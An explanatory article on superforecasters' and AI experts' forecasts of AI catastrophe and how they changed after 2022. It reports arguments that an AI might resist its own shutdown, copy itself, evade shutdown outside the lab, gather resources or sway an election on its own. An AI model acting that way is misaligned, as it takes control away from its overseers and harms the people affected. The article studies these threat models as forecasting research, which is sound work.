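# How superforecasters and AI experts revised their AI forecasts after 2023

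## Who are the forecasters, and what did they predict in 2022?

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has put questions about AI to superforecasters and to experts who work on AI, AI policy or AI risk. Some of the questions are about the next few years, such as when an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others are about how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2100.

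FRI's first large exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. At the end of it, the superforecasters' probability of AI catastrophe was several times lower than the AI experts'. Over the next three years, AI systems improved faster than either group had expected. FRI kept questioning both kinds of forecaster during that time, most regularly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. The XPT is the best record of what forecasters thought to begin with, so it is the baseline for judging whether they changed their minds.

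### How people become superforecasters

The name "superforecaster" comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about geopolitical events, most of them months to a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It signed up thousands of online volunteers, scored their predictions, and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

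The score was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

With thousands of volunteers, a few will finish near the top by luck, and lucky people should fall back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters mostly did not fall back, two years in a row. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts' review of the project's data. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than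 ordinary forecasters were about events 100 days away. Some of this lasting advantage may come from the project's decision to put its top performers together in elite teams, since teamwork is associated with better accuracy.

Superforecasters have shown their skill on short-range questions about politics and economics, though. Karger's examples are who will win a foreign election, what the price of gold will be and whether a country will see protests. Tetlock's earlier research found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Nobody yet knows how much of the superforecasters' skill carries over to questions about a new technology, let alone about the year 2100.

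### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the XPT. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger described the experts as people who publish in their field, or who work in industry and have a strong record on its frontier topics. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. The experts covered nuclear weapons, biological risk, AI and existential risk in general, and many came from the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Only about 30 were AI experts.

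Every participant in the tournament had to forecast the existential risks and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and explain their forecasts in writing. The explanations came to more than five million words. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, including AI extinction. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the expert medians as the opinion of the AI field.

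Forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other directly. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

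Rewarding accuracy is much harder when a question resolves in 2100 than when it resolves in two years, so FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say, and the people who came closest to the groups' actual answers scored highest. People who score well on this measure also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether the same holds for long-range ones. FRI also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments, which gave participants a financial incentive to change each other's minds.

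Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, and in both groups the high scorers gave lower estimates of risk. This may not mean the lower estimates are better, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent years comparing forecasts, so their scores may mostly reflect how well they know one another's views.

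### How likely they thought an AI catastrophe was

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. FRI's researchers spent about six months on the wording of such definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to the end of the species. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

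| Question | Group | Sample | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The 88 superforecasters in these rows do not match the 80 in FRI's headline count.)

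The AI experts' median probabilities for 2100 were between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. The ratios are larger for nearer dates. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million and AI experts put it at one in 5,000, a 200-fold difference, though both groups considered it very unlikely.

The two groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI. They gave virtually the same probability, about 0.004%, of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as an asteroid strike. Karger took this to mean that experts are not simply more alarmed about everything or worse with small probabilities. The groups agree where there is a long historical record to estimate from. The superforecasters did not dismiss AI, either. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one (4% against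 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

In the teams' written summaries, participants with low estimates doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce sufficiently advanced AI without new breakthroughs, and noted that past predictions about advanced AI had a poor record. They also doubted that an AI would kill everyone, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Participants with high estimates answered that an AI might improve itself until it had the means, that it might act first to prevent its own shutdown, and that it would need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand AI control of critical systems because it would be much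 more efficient. The argument about remote populations applies far more to extinction than to catastrophe, which may partly explain why the superforecasters' estimate for extinction was lower than their estimate for catastrophe by a factor of 5.6, compared with 4 for the AI experts.

It is unclear how literally to take such small numbers. In a parallel survey of the public, FRI found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, speaking personally, guessed that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the tournament's designers had not given this effect much attention, so the guess is unconfirmed.

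Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account, that neither group materially shifted the other in four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. They write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence the way probability theory prescribes, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

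The discussion format may also have limited how far participants changed their forecasts. Some who commented on FRI's announcement complained that the discussion took place in slow comment threads, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. One had forgotten the question by then and had only his own notes to go by. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Still, most participants had heard the other side's case and kept their numbers, so the 2022 medians were not first impressions.

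### When they expected transformative AI

The XPT also asked several questions about when advanced AI would arrive, and the answers depended a good deal on the wording. One question asked for the date of the first single system able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046, but their wide ranges (2035 to 2120 and 2029 to 2100) mostly overlap. Another question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. For 2050, the superforecasters gave 20.5% and the AI experts 46%. Both samples were small, with thirty-odd superforecasters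 and nine AI experts answering the question about dates, and only five AI experts answering the one about Bostrom.

A survey at the end of the tournament reached more people. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports answers from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, collected between November 2022 and February 2023. This time participants worked alone and earned nothing for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's real output in some year is more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

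| End-of-tournament survey, median probability | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (23) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 5% |

So in the months around ChatGPT's release, superforecasters gave AGI about a one-in-eight chance of arriving within half a century, and the economic version about one in 26. The AI experts were not much more confident about AGI, but they gave the explosion in growth four times the superforecasters' probability. Karger regards this as a key to the disagreement about risk: the two groups were fairly close on what AI systems would be able to do, and far apart on what would follow in the world. (The survey also asked about extinction if AGI did arrive by 2070, and both groups' estimates rose.)

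The last two rows of the table are inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15%, so the final row describes the same event with thirty more years in which to happen, and its probability should be at least as high. Instead, both medians are lower, and the AI experts' falls from 15% to 5%, so some respondents must have been inconsistent. The wording alone may explain this, since one question used the words "transformative AI" and the other asked only about growth. Hadshar found a similar inconsistency on AGI. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it a probability of at least 50% by 2070. A later change of a few points on questions like these could easily come from a change of wording.

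### What had happened by mid-2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published a report scoring the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI's summary of the report, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Someone who sees AI reach a milestone this much earlier than expected has reason to expect the next milestones sooner as well. If they thought catastrophe was unlikely mainly because powerful AI was far off, they also have reason to raise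 their estimate of that risk. The report is less useful for deciding whose estimate of the danger was right to begin with, because FRI found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

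## How can a change in forecasters' beliefs be measured?

To find out whether forecasters changed their minds, researchers have to ask them again and compare the answers. But a group's median can move even if nobody changes their mind, because different people answer the second time, researchers reword the question, or the date in the question is now a year closer.

### Same people, fresh samples and different people

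The best evidence comes from asking the same people the same question twice. Researchers can then subtract each person's first answer from their second to see how many forecasts rose, how many fell and by how much. People who answer both times are called matched participants.

It is easier to ask a new sample the same question each time, a design called a repeated cross-section. Surveys of authors at machine-learning conferences have mostly worked this way. The method works well if the samples are large and the population stays the same, but the population of AI researchers keeps changing. Later samples contain more people who joined the field recently, and people who join during a boom may expect more of AI than those who joined earlier. The average forecast could then rise without anyone revising their own.

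The weakest evidence comes from comparing different people's answers to similar questions, as many comparisons with the XPT do. For example, FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey that asked LEAP's panellists how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. The XPT used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, but it had only about 30 AI experts. Even if all of them had joined LEAP, they would make up less than a tenth of its experts. They had also spent months arguing with superforecasters in teams, whereas LEAP's panellists answer alone. Any of these differences could make the two medians differ.

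### How dropouts can look like a change of mind

A problem with panels is that people drop out. Suppose 100 panellists each estimate the probability of some event, and 60 sceptics say 10% while 40 believers say 50%. When the researchers ask again a year later, nobody has changed their mind, but 30 of the sceptics and 5 of the believers no longer answer.

| | Sceptics (10%) | Believers (50%) | Median | Mean |
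|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 60 | 40 | 10% | 26% |
| Second survey | 30 | 35 | 50% | 31.5% |

The median has jumped from 10% to 50%. If the researchers compare only the 65 people who answered both times, they correctly find no change, since the median of those 65 was already 50% in the first survey. Dropouts can also hide a real shift. If 35 believers had left instead, and every sceptic had gone up from 10% to 15%, the mean would have fallen from 26% to about 18%, even though everyone who changed their forecast had raised it.

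Matching can't show what the 35 people who left now think, and people who stay on an AI panel for a year may follow AI news more closely than those who quit. Panellists may also learn from taking part. LEAP's panellists can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once FRI publishes the results, and FRI plans to tell them how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Someone who revises a forecast for these reasons has changed their mind, but experts outside the panel may not have.

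Even when nobody leaves, a fixed deadline makes changes in belief harder to measure, because the time remaining shrinks. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. At the end of 2025, she should put the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 at about 23%. If it still hasn't happened a year later, she should say about 19%, even though she still thinks the yearly chance is 5%. If she says 23% again, she has become a little more confident that it is coming soon.

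### Who is on the LEAP panel?

FRI set up LEAP to follow the same people for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public completed at least one of the first three waves. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

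FRI wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It looked for highly cited authors, people with top-rated papers at machine-learning conferences, contributors to leading AI models, staff at heavily funded AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Twenty people in the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's lists took part. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI invited, and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. To correct for this, FRI gives some people's answers more weight, so that the panel resembles the original list in age, experience, employer and so on. It also gives each of the four categories equal weight. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting made no substantial difference to the results. But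 weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people who accepted the invitation and people of the same age, job and affiliation who ignored it.

Most of the superforecasters come from the IARPA tournament, and the rest qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. FRI invited 67 superforecasters. The members of the public mostly come from earlier FRI studies in which they put in a lot of effort. FRI weights them to match the US population, but they are probably more engaged than the average opinion poll respondent.

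FRI pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

The number of experts completing the LEAP survey fell by 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, and by 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 expert respondents. A 23% fall to 277 would require about 360 experts in Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves, so FRI must have counted in more than one way.) FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 by the spring of 2026. Since 399 had completed at least one of the first three waves, LEAP lost at most roughly a third of its original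 forecasters in nine months. That is about the loss in the made-up example, so changes in LEAP's overall medians are somewhat suspect unless FRI also gives the figures for matched participants.

### What do panellists answer, and when?

Each wave has five or six questions. FRI calls the survey monthly, though the first ten waves took about a year.

| Wave | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025, from June | General AI progress, jobs, self-driving taxis, AI's long-run impact |
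| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | AI in science and medicine |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | Adoption and social effects |
| 4 | Between Wave 3 and April 2026 | AI research and development, technology companies |
| 5–7 | Between Wave 4 and April 2026 | Security and geopolitics, economic effects, robotics |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Long-run impact, arrival of AGI |
| 9 | Between Waves 8 and 10 | Catastrophe, democratic backsliding, cybercrime |
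| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Health, life expectancy, growth, life satisfaction |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) built some waves around a particular argument. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that FRI designed Wave 4 to test expectations about whether AI systems will speed up AI research and so cause an explosion in capabilities. FRI asks other questions only once, about a subject in the news.

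FRI plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year. It did this first in Wave 8, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040. Waves stay open for weeks (three for Wave 8, four for Wave 2), so panellists who answer early may know less than those who answer late. For example, three days before Wave 8 closed, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a new result on a benchmark the panellists were forecasting.

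For quantities, FRI usually asks each panellist for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Panellists think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of being below their 25th percentile, an even chance of being above or below their 50th, and a one-in-four chance of being above their 75th. In Wave 3, FRI asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the experts' median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gave those numbers and a year later gave 16%, 18% and 20% would have become much surer without moving their central forecast, and FRI would miss that change if it asked only for the 50th percentile.

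Murphy and colleagues also calculated that 49% of the spread in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among experts. When experts disagree this much, it matters who drops out of the panel.

Panellists also give reasons for their forecasts, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These reasons should help researchers tell whether a panellist whose forecast changes has seen new evidence or has just read the question differently.

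FRI shows panellists background information with each question, which can also affect comparisons. In the question about work hours, it gave the current figure as 2%, from an early version of a study by economists. A later version implied about 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure the experts saw, but only about four times the revised one. If FRI asks again and shows the higher figure, forecasts may rise because people start from a higher number, even if they expect no faster growth than before.

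### How can FRI score a forecast about 2050?

FRI awards its accuracy prizes using rules under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. For probabilities it uses the Brier score. For percentiles it penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. At the 25th percentile, it penalises an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Someone whose 25th percentile for work hours was 9% would lose 3 points if the true figure was 5%, and 1 point if it was 13%.

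This works when there is a true figure to look up. Many LEAP questions resolve from official statistics, company reports or benchmark results. For questions without such a figure, FRI plans to ask the panellists on the closing date for their best estimate of the truth, and to score the earlier forecasts against that.

Questions about AGI are harder, because people may still be arguing about whether it exists long after it arrives. In Wave 8, FRI therefore asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year this would happen. This gives the question a definite answer, but forecasters now have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. A panellist might expect AGI in 2045 but expect most experts to agree that it exists only in 2050.

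It also gives panellists little reason to be accurate today, since the prize could be decades away and FRI has committed to running LEAP only until about 2028. FRI is testing ways to pay people immediately according to how their answers compare with other panellists', such as the reciprocal scoring it used in the XPT, but it used none of these in the first three waves. The question FRI has repeated, about AI's impact by 2040, will never resolve. FRI considered it inherently subjective, and in Wave 1 it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

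### The dispute over the progress scenarios

In Wave 1, FRI described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counts if some AI system has it, even if few people use it. The system has to cost no more than a suitable human professional would earn in the same time, and it should usually be at least as reliable.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
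|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes good literature reviews, rarely solves hard problems | Helps labs make rapid but incremental advances | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, such as cures for individual cancers |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept, with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
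| Cars | None can drive everywhere a human can | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the first version of their paper, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario.

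Critics objected that a share of panellists is not a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it isn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The share she expects on average is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the share she thinks most likely is 10%. So she might reasonably enter 26% or 10%, and if she misreads the question she will enter 20%. (FRI scores single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards 26%.)

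Some people probably misread it. The scenarios are about three pages long, and a footnote in the original paper also described the question as one about probability. One respondent later admitted making this mistake. FRI had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, from the first three waves because panellists had understood it in opposite ways.

FRI's researchers replied that they had asked about the panel's future vote so that they could score the answers. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but FRI can count votes. The researchers also argued that a whole panel's judgment is more reliable than any one member's, and that this one question had little effect on their main findings. By early December they had corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the best fit. The new wording describes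 the question accurately, but we still don't know which question people thought they were answering. The 23% is best read as a rough sign that experts considered rapid progress less likely than not.

Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, partly because it included household robots. One of the paper's co-authors answered that panellists only had to pick the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose "slow". The co-author added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If so, the 28% combines expected votes from people with very different views of what AI can do now.

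Panellists were also predicting the votes of a panel whose makeup differed from FRI's description. FRI told them that it was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry and 35% policy, but among the experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, the shares were about 22%, 20%, 22% and 35%. If the panel has changed again or disbanded by December 2030, FRI says it will recruit one with the proportions it originally gave.

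The scenarios are easier to interpret when FRI tells panellists which one to assume. In Wave 10, the median expert forecast a US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 years if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Someone with those views who shifts ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their overall forecast by a year. They have changed their mind about AI progress but not about its effect on health. To tell these two kinds of revision apart, FRI needs to repeat the conditional forecasts and also ask how likely each scenario is.

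The 2025 answers are a poor baseline for the second of these. If FRI repeats the old question word for word, people who misread it in 2025 will probably misread it again, so a change among matched participants would at least show which way opinion had moved. If FRI asks directly for probabilities, it will get a clearer answer that it can't compare with the 23%. It could give each version to a random half of the panel, but each sample would be smaller. In Wave 8, FRI asked a third question, when the rapid scenario would arrive, so those answers can't be compared with the 2025 ones either.

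## Did debate in 2023, just after GPT-4, change minds about AI risk?

In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about as much after four months of debate as they had at the start. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for AI risk, that the experts weren't its best advocates, or that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. FRI tested these explanations in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, by having a smaller group spend more time debating. After eight weeks, each side could describe the other's views well, but the debate had changed their forecasts very little.

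FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, a method in which people who disagree try to describe each other's positions fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Who took part

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%.

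FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and AI experts are in general. The concerned group initially put the chance of an outcome only slightly broader than extinction at 25%, while the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3%.

The sceptics began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of the discussion was on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might settle the disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median concerned participant spent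 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80, so too little exposure to the arguments probably doesn't explain why the sceptics weren't persuaded.

### How far the forecasts moved

FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or world economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is far worse than what the XPT counted as an AI catastrophe.

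| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's forecasts fell. Six of its members lowered theirs and none raised them. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. They might have made the same change without talking to a sceptic. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability to an AI takeover that stops short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.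 Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose, while their mean fell slightly.

The severity of the definition explains only part of the gap. FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much either. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since someone can summarise an argument without fully understanding it. Some participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them.

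### How FRI measured a crux

FRI also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change a participant's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, most with a 2030 deadline, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. It then developed four questions in more detail and asked for about an hour on each.

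For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. FRI could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%, thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her risk estimate to 28% if one did. To be consistent, she must put the risk at about 15.7% if none does, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

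FRI used two measures. The value of information is how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their forecast, averaged over "yes" and "no". An event that would greatly alarm someone scores low if they think it almost impossible. The value of discrimination is how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they both know the answer. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

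The question that did most to bring people together was about METR, then called ARC Evals. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the lab? These are the answers from the pair in the middle of the 121, under FRI's aliases:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
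|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

This question was the best short-term crux that 22 people found in two months. FRI gave "yes" a 22.2% chance, a kind of average of the pair's forecasts. The gap between the pair would be 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no", so they should expect a gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. FRI reports a reduction of 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

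The gap between Yael and Blake would narrow only if the answer is "no", because Yael would then worry less. If the answer is "yes", Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight percentage points and Blake's by 0.02, so they would end up further apart. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

The numbers are also rough. FRI asked almost the same question in two versions, and the concerned group's median probability of a "yes" was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version.

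The sceptics' low starting point partly explains this result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. FRI also didn't ask how people would react if several of the events happened together, which might change their forecasts much more than any single event.

### What participants said would change their minds

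The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. The sceptics started from a risk of 0.1% and the concerned group from 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% |
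| War between major powers | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI's researchers think the most likely reason is that participants would assume their peers had learned something important. The groups trusted each other's authorities much less. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they wouldn't change their own views at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg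 and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%.

Sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous. Progress in maths or coding barely affected their estimates. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if AI systems wrote journal articles and popular apps. So a superforecaster who was surprised by AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad but left their estimate of extinction unchanged would be doing roughly what these sceptics had said they would do.

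Explosive economic growth was harder to interpret. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. No sceptic gave a higher figure than any concerned participant. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would signal higher risk, eight thought it would signal lower risk and four saw no connection. Some argued that people could only get that much growth out of AI if they had learned to control it, while others thought AI that powerful would be dangerous.

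### Did they agree about the next thousand years?

The groups agreed more about whether AI would eventually do great harm. At one participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of these, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

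| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, more than the 30% implied by their last row, because the medians come from separate questions. Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023. Still, the pattern suggests the groups disagreed largely about timing. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three sceptics said this would never happen, and some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad.

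The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots would take longer to develop than software, and companies and governments might decide not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned.

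*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) is a forum post summarising the project. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the focus on extinction was confusing. He considered extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and otherwise had views similar to the concerned group's. Someone with his views could look moderate on FRI's main question and still be very worried that humans will lose control.

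### Why neither side gave way

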